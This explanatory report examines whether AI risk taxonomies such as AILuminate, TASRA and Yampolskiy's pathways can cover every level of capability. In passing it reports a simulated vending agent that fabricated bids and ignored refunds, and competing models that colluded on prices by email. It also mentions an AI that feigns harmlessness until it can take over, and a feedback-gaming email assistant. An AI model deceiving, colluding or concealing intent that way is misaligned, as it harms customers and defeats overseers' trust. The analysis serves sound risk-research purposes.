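# Whether a Taxonomy of AI Risks Can Be Complete at Every Level of Capability

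## What it would mean for a risk taxonomy to be complete

A taxonomy of AI risks sorts the ways AI could do harm into named classes, with rules for deciding which class a given risk belongs to. Companies use such taxonomies to decide what to test before a release, and regulators use them to decide what to ask about. Gaps in a taxonomy matter because a risk that has no class can easily go untested. Some authors hold that a single taxonomy can cover every AI system, from today's language models to machines far more capable than any person. Others expect more capable or differently built systems to bring risks that no current taxonomy includes.

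A list of hazards written for chatbots shows the difficulty. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons that gives a chatbot 12,000 prompts and checks its replies for 12 classes of hazardous content. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Five more cover nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy breaches and intellectual property violations. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice (on elections, money, health or law), count as hazards only in some settings. Each class has a rule for replies, so that a reply may describe a violent crime, for instance, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. The test looks at one text prompt and one text reply at a time.

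We can apply the same list to an agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, when it runs a company. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put AI models in charge of a simulated software firm for 500 days, starting with a million dollars in cash and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large clients and posts on social media. Agents also run real businesses. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reported that the testing company Andon Labs went from one vending machine to AI-run stores and cafes in about a year. In a simulated vending business, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds while earning a record score, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude,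 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that three competing models in that simulation also began to coordinate their prices by email.

These acts fit the twelve classes badly. An invented bid looks like fraud, which AILuminate puts under nonviolent crimes, but that class covers replies that help or encourage a crime, and here the agent commits the act itself. When the agent ignores a refund, there is no reply to grade. Price coordination happens between several systems, and each email might pass the test when read alone. An assessor could stretch "nonviolent crimes" to cover some of these acts, but testers could then no longer use the class to decide what to look for.

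The list is even harder to apply to a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how to grade AI systems, suggests that such a system might have skills that no human has, perhaps including decoding thoughts from brain signals. Decoding thoughts would presumably go under privacy, where AILuminate's examples are home addresses, log-in credentials and bank account numbers. A superintelligence that gradually took over the decisions people now make for themselves, without breaking any law or writing anything offensive, would pass all twelve checks.

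AILuminate's makers wrote it for general-purpose chatbots, so none of this is a fault in it. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version, states that the classes in that version did not cover every possible hazard. The case shows that "complete" has no meaning until someone names the systems and harms a taxonomy is supposed to cover.

### Hazard, harm and risk

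Harm is damage to people or to things they value. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences, a definition that Ghosh and colleagues take from the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation). If a chatbot writes a recipe for nerve gas, the recipe is a hazard and a poisoning would be the harm. The risk depends on how likely the poisoning is and how many people it would hurt.

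Makers of taxonomies often use "risk" in a looser sense. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks from 74 published frameworks, follows the Society for Risk Analysis and defines an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This sense suits the question of completeness better, since a taxonomy should have a place for an event before anyone can estimate its probability.

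A taxonomy is exhaustive if every risk belongs to at least one class, and mutually exclusive if no risk belongs to more than one. A complete taxonomy only has to be exhaustive. Human raters for AILuminate, for example, only need to decide whether a reply breaks any of the rules, so it doesn't matter if a reply breaks two. Slattery and colleagues found that many published taxonomies accept overlap to cover more risks, while others stay short and leave gaps.

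*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines four widely used terms for broad kinds of AI risk. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately has the system cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that human checkers do not catch. A mistake is a harm that the system causes unknowingly, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A structural risk arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

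### Levels of capability

A claim about "every level of capability" needs a scale. The best-known one is "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks it does that well). It classes each system as narrow or general and gives it a level from 0 to 5.

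| Level | Performance | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue |
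| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a general system at Level 5. A system may do much better on some tasks than its level suggests, so "all general systems at Level 2" includes systems with Level 5 skills in a field such as chemistry. A taxonomy for Level 2 has to cover any risks those skills create.

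*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the scale needs more detail on how percentiles relate to levels and has no fixed procedure for revisions. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find a choice between "narrow" and "general" too coarse and propose five degrees of generality. The levels are therefore rough marks on a continuum, but they are enough to state the range of capability a taxonomy is meant to cover.

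Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of September 2023 at Level 1. By October 2026 such models could solve difficult mathematics and write sophisticated code but still made basic logical mistakes, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In it, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and names continuous learning and memory as part of what is still missing. In the simulated company, only three of the models that Chen and colleagues tested in mid-2026 finished with more money than they started with, and a simple rule-based program beat every model tested.

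### Logical and epistemic completeness

Let T be a taxonomy with classes C₁ to Cₙ. Let D be its domain: the systems, capability levels and harms that its makers claim to cover. T is logically complete on D if every risk in D belongs to at least one class in T. In symbols:

D ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

A risk can be a counterexample whether or not anyone has thought of it. Choosing a modest D makes the claim of completeness much easier to defend. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of 37 risk classes for AI in India's digital public services, expressly leaves out superintelligence, so a risk that only a superintelligence could pose is not a counterexample to it.

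Logical completeness can also be very easy to achieve. In *TASRA*, which sorts risks by accountability, Critch and Russell (2023) point out that one could sort every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number. The two classes would cover every risk, but nobody would learn anything from them.

People who want a complete taxonomy usually want more than logical completeness. "Epistemic completeness" has no settled definition, so this report uses its own. A taxonomy is epistemically complete on D if it is logically complete on D, its classes are specific enough for people to recognise each kind of risk before it does harm, and people have good reason to believe that it meets both conditions.

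The prime-number scheme fails the demand for recognition, and a more serious scheme can fail it too. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger drew up a grid whose rows run from present narrow AI to a "galactic" AI of the far future. The columns show whose agency is at work, such as human error, AI that does not share human values, or the interaction of many agents. They filled the grid with several dozen scenarios and then wrote that some of the most serious were probably missing. Even if every possible AI catastrophe has a cell somewhere in the grid, the grid gives no warning of a catastrophe that nobody has written into its cell.

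Going through the cases one by one cannot give anyone good reason to believe that a taxonomy is complete. Morris and colleagues hold that no one can list all the tasks that a sufficiently general intelligence could carry out. If so, no one can list all the ways those tasks could go wrong either. Good reason has to come instead from an argument that the classes divide up the whole domain, or from evidence that the taxonomy can classify risks its makers had not seen. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can reliably place novel risks in their classes.

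### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who calls a taxonomy complete may mean any of these:

- It is complete for the record: every risk that people have written down so far has a class.
- It is complete at one level: every risk from every possible system at a given capability level has a class, including systems nobody has built.
- It is complete at every level: the same holds for all possible systems, up to and including superintelligence.

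A taxonomy can be made complete for the record, as Slattery and colleagues show. They collected 1,725 entries, tested two existing taxonomies on them, and revised the taxonomies until they covered every relevant entry. About 13% of the entries stayed outside the taxonomy of harms because they lacked detail or did not describe a risk. Because the taxonomies were revised to fit these entries, their good fit is only weak evidence that they cover risks outside the collection. Slattery and colleagues expect new categories to emerge as AI grows more autonomous and as developers combine language models with robots.

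Classes that cover everything in the record may not cover all of D, because the record is only a part of D. If someone in 2023 had collected only harmful chatbot replies and built classes to hold every one of them, the scheme would have been complete for its record but would have had no class for the vending agent's ignored refunds. This example does not require superintelligence, so completeness for the record does not ensure completeness even at one level of capability.

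A taxonomy that is complete at Level 2 may not be complete at every level, since more capable systems may do things that no Level 2 system can. A taxonomy that is complete at every level is also complete at Level 2 and for the record, so a single risk without a class, at any level, would show that it is incomplete. The record already contains speculation about superintelligence, such as the far-future rows of Turchin and Denkenberger, so a taxonomy may have many entries about machines that do not exist and still miss something that an ordinary shop-keeping agent will do next year.

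It is easy to slip from one strength of completeness claim to another. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks (close to what Shah and colleagues call structural). They mean the scheme to cover risks that may arise later as well as those they discuss. They also grant that many risks combine several causes or resist clear categorisation. A risk that fit no class would count against completeness, but a risk with several causes does not, because it belongs to more than one class.

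### Four bases for sorting

Taxonomies also differ in what they sort by. Some sort by cause, or how the harm comes about. One of Slattery and colleagues' two taxonomies does this, with a place for unintentional harms that occur after deployment. Others sort by responsible actor. Critch and Russell, for example, have a class called "diffusion of responsibility" for harms where no one in particular is primarily responsible. Sorting by means groups harms by method or instrument, as with "cyber offence" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Sorting by outcome groups them by the damage done, as with "environmental harm" in Slattery and colleagues' other taxonomy.

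The same event can be classified on each basis. For the vending agent's invented bid, the cause is the pursuit of profit, the responsible actor is the agent (or the firm that deployed it), the means is deception, and the outcome is a financial loss for whoever relied on the bid. Classes on different bases therefore do not correspond one to one. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), for example, matched the European class "cyber offence" with two AILuminate classes, intellectual property violations and privacy violations.

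Many lists classify risks on more than one basis. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a widely used taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, whose six groups include malicious use (based on the actor's intent), misinformation (a means), and socioeconomic and environmental harms (an outcome). A mixed list can be practical, but it is hard to check for gaps because its classes don't share a basis. If they did, one could at least ask whether they cover all the possibilities.

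## Classifying by questions that leave nothing out

A series of yes-or-no questions can produce classes that share a basis. The first question divides all risks into those for which the answer is yes and those for which it is no. Another question can then split either group in the same way, without leaving out any risk. This is the strongest argument that a taxonomy can be complete, because it requires neither a list of known risks nor a forecast of what future machines will do. It seems to apply equally to a chatbot and a superintelligence.

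Let Q₁ to Qₙ be questions that each have a yes-or-no answer for every risk in the domain D. A risk belongs to class Cᵢ if Qᵢ is the first question answered "no" for that risk, and to Cₙ₊₁ if every answer is "yes". Each risk has either exactly one first "no" or only yeses, so it belongs to exactly one class. This proof holds whatever the questions are about and however capable the systems in D are, as long as every question has an answer for every risk.

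### Fault trees

The method comes from safety engineering. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, describes how an analyst picks an undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards to its causes, then to the causes of those causes, down to basic faults in hardware, software or human conduct. Symbols called gates join the events. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do. For example, a plant with two diesel generators and a battery loses its on-site power only when all three fail. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough. A valve, for instance, may be closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test.

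An OR gate is a small taxonomy. "Valve closed through human error" is the same event as "valve closed", with a more specific cause. The analyst can split the human error further into forgetting to reopen the valve after a test and shutting it by accident during maintenance.

Critch and Russell adopted this part of the method for *TASRA*. They reason that if the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the end points must cover all the cases. A tree can easily break this rule. The valve's tree lists only the causes somebody thought of (hardware failure, human error and testing), so it omits sabotage. Splitting the causes into "hardware failure" and "anything else" would cover every case, but "anything else" gives a maintenance crew very little information.

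Engineers don't usually claim to have covered everything that could go wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a fault tree are not exhaustive, because the analyst includes only those that seem realistic. Critch and Russell can claim to cover everything because they divide the risks at each step with a yes-or-no question.

### The six types in TASRA

Their tree starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a whole society. The five questions that follow are all about the people who made the technology.

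| Question | Class if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Does one unified group, such as a company or an army, bear the main accountability for creating it? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| 2. Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| 3. Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| 4. Do they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference |
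| 5. Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

If the answer to all five is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell illustrate the first four types with fictional stories. For Type 1 they imagine a "production web", in which companies automate their management and then nearly all their other jobs, until automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing trade mainly with one another. Nobody runs the web as a whole, and it slowly uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. In the Type 2 story, a chatbot gives advice on personal stress. It does well in a six-month trial, but the trial includes no whole groups of friends. After its release, more than half of people in their twenties use it, friends receive the same advice to get away from what is stressing them, and many quit their jobs or studies together.

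In a Type 3 story, governments use mediation software that has learned to keep its users engaged. It settles their short-term disputes while tying them into agreements too complicated to manage without it. In a Type 4 story, a company's automated testing finds that the company gains users when its product makes them cause problems for one another. Some employees object, but an outside audit finds no conclusive evidence because nobody can interpret the testing system. Critch and Russell give no stories for Types 5 and 6, but they mention delivery-drone software that criminals adapt to carry explosives (Type 5) and the use of AI in war and law enforcement (Type 6).

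The drone example shows that a risk can have a class without everyone agreeing on which one. If a well-meaning company wrote the software, its creators intended no harm, so a literal reading of the questions puts the case in one of Types 2 to 4. The tree lists the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. To reach Type 5, an assessor has to count the criminals who modified the software as its creators. The assessor therefore needs a rule about who counts as a creator.

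Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only so far as it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They don't treat exhaustiveness as a sign of quality, as their example of sorting by prime-numbered days shows. They classified risks by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. In the post announcing *TASRA*, Critch hoped the paper would make the case for "logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks". The main risk the tree brings out is harm from many systems interacting, which is easy to miss when people picture a single misaligned machine.

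*TASRA* makes another concession about Type 1, describing it as a hedge in case Types 2 to 6 are not exhaustive. A strict yes-or-no tree should not need a hedge. This one does because questions 2 to 5 all concern what "the creators" expect, intend or are, and those questions may have no answer if no unified group created the technology. Question 1 removes such cases before anyone has to answer the others.

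### Why Critch and Russell call an earlier taxonomy incomplete

Critch and Russell used the same point against an older scheme. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. The cause is a deliberate act, a design mistake, something in the system's environment, or a change the system made to itself, and the system becomes dangerous either before or after deployment. This gives eight pathways, shown here with one of Yampolskiy's examples for each.

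| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the code | The designers give it goals that conflict with human values | Researchers extract a complete AI from a signal from space | A self-improving AI starts to pursue goals of its own |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses its goal, so it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it | It misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips one bit in memory | A superhuman AI acts harmless until it can take over |

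Slattery and colleagues used the scheme as the starting point for their taxonomy of causes. Critch and Russell call the scheme useful but non-exhaustive, because it assumes that the creators of a system share one intention. When several systems built for different purposes do harm together, there may be no single intention to judge the result against, in which case neither "on purpose" nor "by mistake" fits.

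Yampolskiy has a partial reply. His "environment" column covers miscellaneous causes in a system's surroundings, which include other AI systems. He also wrote that groups of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe. However, he put that remark under "independently, after deployment", a class for systems that change themselves, and safe systems can interact badly without changing. So the objection holds, although it exposes a missing class more than a risk he had overlooked. He grants that most of the problems he lists could fit several categories. According to *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), he also considers it important to prove formally that a taxonomy is complete. His grid has no such proof, and one would be hard to give unless "environment" meant "every other external cause".

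### The flash crash and the email helper

On May 6, 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell's TASRA gives this "flash crash" as an example of Type 1, since no one in particular was primarily responsible.

The details make the classification less clear. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five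 seconds, after which their price stabilised and began to recover.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the accounts that acted as go-betweens, including the high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the sale. The high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. This makes it hard to say how or when their programs "became dangerous", as Yampolskiy's grid requires.

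Another possible culprit emerged years later. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2016), announced a settlement in which the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao admitted to manipulating the same market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he used an automated program, among other techniques, to place thousands of orders he did not intend to trade. The orders misled other traders about supply and demand.

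The class depends on which technology the assessor asks about. If it is all the trading programs together, no unified group is accountable, and the crash is Type 1. If it is the mutual fund's program, the crash is Type 2, because the program has an accountable owner who presumably did not expect it to affect the whole market. Sarao's program is probably Type 2 as well, even though he meant to deceive people, because the question about expected impact comes before the one about intended harm. A crime with unexpectedly large effects is therefore never classed as "criminal weaponization". All three readings yield a class, as the proof implies, but they suggest different responses. The five-second pause took effect without anyone having to know who was responsible.

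Another story in *TASRA* describes a single agent that does more harm than its makers expected. A company with over a billion users adds an assistant that drafts email replies and privately explains the reasons for them. The assistant learns from positive feedback whenever a user sends its draft, and users send more drafts when its explanations make them nervous. Over time it teaches people to keep secrets and to fear offending one another, and years pass before everyone notices.

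One company made the assistant, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The company presumably expected a product with a billion users to have a major impact, but it did not expect a substantial risk, so the harm is Type 3. If a small team had released the same assistant as a side project and it had spread unexpectedly, the harm would be Type 2. If the company had noticed the pattern after a year and kept the feature because it increased usage, the harm would be Type 4 from then on. The program and the damage are the same in all three versions, so the type depends on what the makers believed and when they believed it.

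Such distinctions help a court or regulator decide whom to hold accountable, but are much less useful to the makers before release. If the company correctly predicted that its assistant would harm society, it would expect a substantial risk, and the case would no longer be Type 3. By definition, the makers of a Type 3 technology cannot recognise it as Type 3 in advance, although an outsider might. The tree can therefore be logically complete without being epistemically complete, which requires that people can recognise each kind of risk before it does harm.

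The same applies at higher levels of capability. A superintelligence whose makers expected great benefits and little danger would be Type 3 if it harmed everyone, so the taxonomy covers it but puts it in the same class as an email assistant.

### Coverage and content

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a class tells people about what to do. Let M be the mitigation that a risk needs and C the class it belongs to. The entropy H(M) is the uncertainty about the mitigation before anyone classifies the risk, and H(M|C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information:

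I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M|C)

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose there are four equally likely mitigations. Then H(M) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The numbers below are illustrative and don't measure a real taxonomy.

| What the tree does | H(M\|C) | I(C; M) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts by whether the day of the month is prime | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Narrows the choice to two of the four mitigations | 1 bit | 1 bit |
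| Has a class for each mitigation and is right 70% of the time, with errors spread evenly | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Always identifies the right mitigation | 0 bits | 2 bits |

All four trees are exhaustive, so proving that a tree covers everything reveals nothing about where it stands in the last column.

Moving down the table from the prime-number tree requires more specific questions, which are more likely to lack an answer for an unfamiliar system. Any event on Earth happens on a day that is either prime or not, so that question always has an answer. The question "does the reward rise when users are anxious?" would have led straight to the fault in the email assistant, but it makes sense only for systems that learn from rewards and have users. Questions that are both informative and universal may exist, but they are hard to find, so in practice there is a trade-off between coverage and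 content.

*TASRA* falls somewhere between the extremes. Critch and Russell suggest different remedies for different types. For Type 1, they want institutions that monitor how companies' algorithms interact. For Type 2, they suggest systems that act more cautiously as the number of copies grows, because one person can safely follow a bot's advice to have lunch in Central Park, but a million people doing so would cause a crush. For Type 3, one proposal is to build systems that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. For Type 4, they emphasise audits, industry standards and AI that people can interpret.

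The remedies overlap, though. Critch and Russell note that protections against criminal weaponization could also keep weapons from states without strong AI laboratories, and interpretable systems would presumably help with Type 3 as well as Type 4. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* describes similar overlap for Yampolskiy's pathways and those in other taxonomies. Some methods for closing off pathways recur, and some pathways may have no sufficient method. Knowing a risk's class would therefore reduce uncertainty about what to do, but not remove it.

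### What the questions take for granted

The proof applies only to risks in D, and in a tree the condition at the root determines what D contains. Critch and Russell's root condition is harm at the scale of a society, which includes harms to individuals only when they are widespread enough. Their tree would exclude the vending agent that ignored refunds, because a few unhappy customers are not a societal harm. That is a legitimate choice of domain, but it means the tree is exhaustive only for societal-scale harms.

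A vaguer root causes more trouble, because people who disagree about what harm is will disagree about which cases to put through the tree. Yampolskiy points out that one community may regard a system as safe while another regards it as dangerous, and gives the example of an AI that correctly enforces either religious law or liberal democracy. If a superintelligence gradually took over people's decisions and left them content, some would call this a grave harm and others a success. The five questions cannot settle that dispute, because they apply only after someone has decided that harm occurred.

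The other requirement is that every question has an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's definition, by which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "What did the creators intend?" presupposes that there were creators and that they had an intention. The reply "there were no creators" corrects the question, and most theorists do not count a correction as a direct answer.

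A yes-or-no question can classify every risk only if "no" is a correct answer when the question presupposes something false. Whether it is depends on the theory of presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes a family of theories that goes back to Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson. Strawson held that a statement with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. On that view, "the creators intend harm" has no truth value when there are no creators, so the risk fits neither branch. Bertrand Russell had treated such statements as false. On his view the answer is "no" and the risk has a class, but the class is misleading. In the TASRA tree without its first question, a "no" about expected impact would put a system that nobody made under "bigger than expected", as if its creators had misjudged it.

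The first question in *TASRA*, whether a unified group exists, deals with much of this, because "no" is a valid answer even when there were no creators at all. But Type 1 then becomes very mixed. It would include Yampolskiy's AI from a space signal alongside the flash crash and the production web, although no group on Earth shared responsibility for creating that AI. Better oversight of how companies' algorithms interact would not reduce the risk from such an AI.

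The first question still rests on some assumptions. Even if a company is a unified group, its staff may disagree about what their product will do, which makes it unclear what "the creators" expect. Their expectations may also change after release, as in the variations on the email assistant, so the question must specify a date. When AI systems build other AI systems, an assessor must decide whether the builders count as creators and whether they can intend anything. Yampolskiy's grid has a comparable weakness, since "before or after deployment" presupposes a moment of deployment. He concedes that the line is very blurry for AI that improves itself.

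One fix is to add a third branch to every question for cases where the question does not apply. Every risk then falls into one of the three branches, because the question either has a yes-or-no answer for that risk or does not. For the five TASRA questions, this would give up to 11 classes instead of six. But the new classes are residual classes, whose risks have nothing in common except that a question did not apply to them, and this is little help in choosing a mitigation.

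In the earlier illustration, the tree always identifies the right one of four mitigations. Suppose it now sends a share p of risks to a "does not apply" branch that gives no information about which mitigation they need. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits for those risks and 0 for the rest, so the mutual information is 2(1 − p) bits. That is 1.8 bits when a tenth of risks go to the extra branch and 1 bit when half do. If more capable systems made the questions inapplicable more often, the mutual information would fall towards zero, even though every risk would still have a class.

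Another repair is to ask questions that presuppose less. "Did any person expect this harm?" can be answered for the AI from space, the flash crash and a company with divided staff. But it puts a warning from one junior engineer in the same class as a plan the whole board approved, and a regulator would want to treat those two very differently.

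## The "other" category and risks nobody has thought of

Anyone can make a list of risks logically complete by adding a class for "other". If the list has the domain D and the classes C₁ to Cₙ, the new class O holds whatever remains:

O = D \ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

Every risk in D then has a class, no matter how capable the system behind it is. "Other" also covers risks that a tree's questions do not apply to, much as Type 1 in *TASRA* covers harms for which no single group is accountable.

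The extra class lets an assessor record a strange incident instead of dropping it or stretching "fraud" to fit. It also lets the probabilities of all the classes add up to one without implying that the named classes cover everything. But nobody can write a test prompt about "other", so adding it brings the list no closer to epistemic completeness.

The value of the class therefore depends on whether people can say anything useful about risks they haven't thought of, such as how likely those risks are. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked on this problem, mostly for scientific theories and everyday decisions.

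### The catch-all hypothesis

In Bayesian reasoning, a person gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. The probabilities must add up to one, so the hypotheses have to cover every possibility. The statistician George Barnard objected that people can never list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data (*The “catch-all” factor*, a 1962 exchange that a statistics blog republished in 2015).

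One response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if all the listed hypotheses are false. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a book on reasoning about unknown possibilities, name the philosopher Abner Shimony (1970) among those who used a catch-all to make room for scientific theories that nobody had proposed yet. The trouble starts when evidence arrives. Let A and B be the listed hypotheses, K the catch-all and E the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of A:

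P(A|E) = P(E|A)P(A) / [P(E|A)P(A) + P(E|B)P(B) + P(E|K)P(K)]

Suppose an AI agent runs a shop, and the accounts show payments that match no order. The owner thinks of two explanations, a break-in by hackers and a software fault, and gives them probabilities of 50% and 40%. That leaves 10% for the catch-all, "something else". The owner also judges that such payments would appear in 10% of break-ins and 5% of software faults. To update the probability of a break-in, the owner still needs to know how likely such payments would be if the explanation were something else. If the figure is 1%, the probability of a break-in rises to 70%. If it is 90%, the probability of a break-in falls to 31%, and "something else" becomes the leading explanation at 56%.

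The owner has no good way to choose between these numbers. The catch-all is a mixture of specific explanations K₁, K₂ and so on, so P(E|K) is an average over them:

P(E|K) = P(E|K₁)P(K₁|K) + P(E|K₂)P(K₂|K) + …

To calculate P(E|K), the owner would need a list of the explanations nobody has thought of, with a weight for each. Without that list, the owner can still rank the known explanations but can't tell how likely the best one is. A break-in remains two and a half times as likely as a software fault whatever P(E|K) is, because the catch-all changes both probabilities in the same proportion.

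*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) keeps the catch-all but describes it with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In the shop example, letting P(E|K) take any value from 0 to 1 puts the probability of a break-in between 29% and 71%, a range too wide to be of much use. But if the owner had good reason to start with probabilities of only 0.01 for the catch-all, 0.55 for a break-in and 0.44 for a fault, the range would shrink to between 63% and 71%. So it helps to know how probable the catch-all is, even if nobody knows what is in it.

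Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense, because understanding "everything else" means subtracting the known possibilities from some whole, and by assumption nobody can fully articulate that whole. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out, without claiming to cover every way the world might be. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the argument that catch-alls are defective and holds that orthodox Bayesianism can use them to handle new possibilities well.

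For a taxonomy, the strength of the objection depends on the domain. If D is financial losses from chatbots that companies use today, "other" has a fairly clear meaning, because people can tell whether a new case belongs in D. If D is every harm from every possible system up to superintelligence, the objection is much stronger, because people can still write down the formula for O but have little idea what D contains.

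### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that people should expect to have missed important possibilities. He was writing about science, where researchers often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they could think of. This method, which philosophers call eliminative inference, is reliable only if the true theory is likely to be among those considered. A seminar handout by Konstantinou (2022), *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could dare to assert that "no other hypothesis is imaginable".

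Stanford argued from history that today's scientists are probably missing some plausible alternatives to their theories. Scientific communities have repeatedly failed to think of such alternatives, including some that later scientists accepted. One example is special relativity, which, as Steele and Stefánsson point out, nineteenth-century physicists had never considered, let alone rejected.

Safety assessments can have the same structure. A company tests for every class of risk on its list, finds nothing serious and concludes that the system is safe. Even if every test is sound, the conclusion follows only if the list contains every serious risk. Adding an "other" class doesn't solve this problem, because the company cannot test for "other" and rule it out.

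The main reply to Stanford comes from philosophers who think that science gets at least part of the truth. Chakravartty (2007) compares Stanford's argument with the pessimistic induction, an older argument that current theories will probably turn out to be false because many past ones did. He thinks a good answer to the older argument would also deal with Stanford's. Selective realism is such an answer. Its defenders trust only the best-supported parts of a theory and expect them to survive when a better theory replaces it. If those parts do survive, it matters less that nobody has yet thought of the better theory.

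Selective realism may rescue much of our scientific knowledge, but it does little to support a claim of completeness, because it was never meant to show that a list has no gaps. The classes already in a taxonomy may be sound even if others are missing. A company that understands how hackers attack its systems still understands this after it learns that its agents can fix prices by email, but its list of risks was incomplete.

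Other philosophers reply that past failures do not show that scientists are missing anything now. That reply is fair for a mature science whose subject stays the same while generations of researchers search for alternatives. It is less reassuring for AI, because companies release new systems every few months and the people writing taxonomies have had little time to search.

### Refinement and expansion

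Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if the person could take it into account in a decision without further evidence or reflection. People can therefore be unaware of something because they lack the concept or because it has slipped their mind. The team that approves a release may be unaware of a risk that another team described in an old report.

Awareness can grow in two ways, by expansion and by refinement. In one of their examples, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat considers only whether the rent will go up. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell the flat, which is neither a higher rent nor the same rent. This is expansion, because the new possibility lies outside all the old ones. Next the tenant hears that interest rates might rise, which would affect the cost of buying. This is refinement, because it splits the old possibilities into more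 specific ones, such as "buy, and rates rise" and "buy, and rates stay put".

*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), models the two kinds of growth precisely. The model starts from the acts a person can choose and the consequences the person can imagine. A state of the world assigns one consequence to each act, so the number of conceivable states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of acts.

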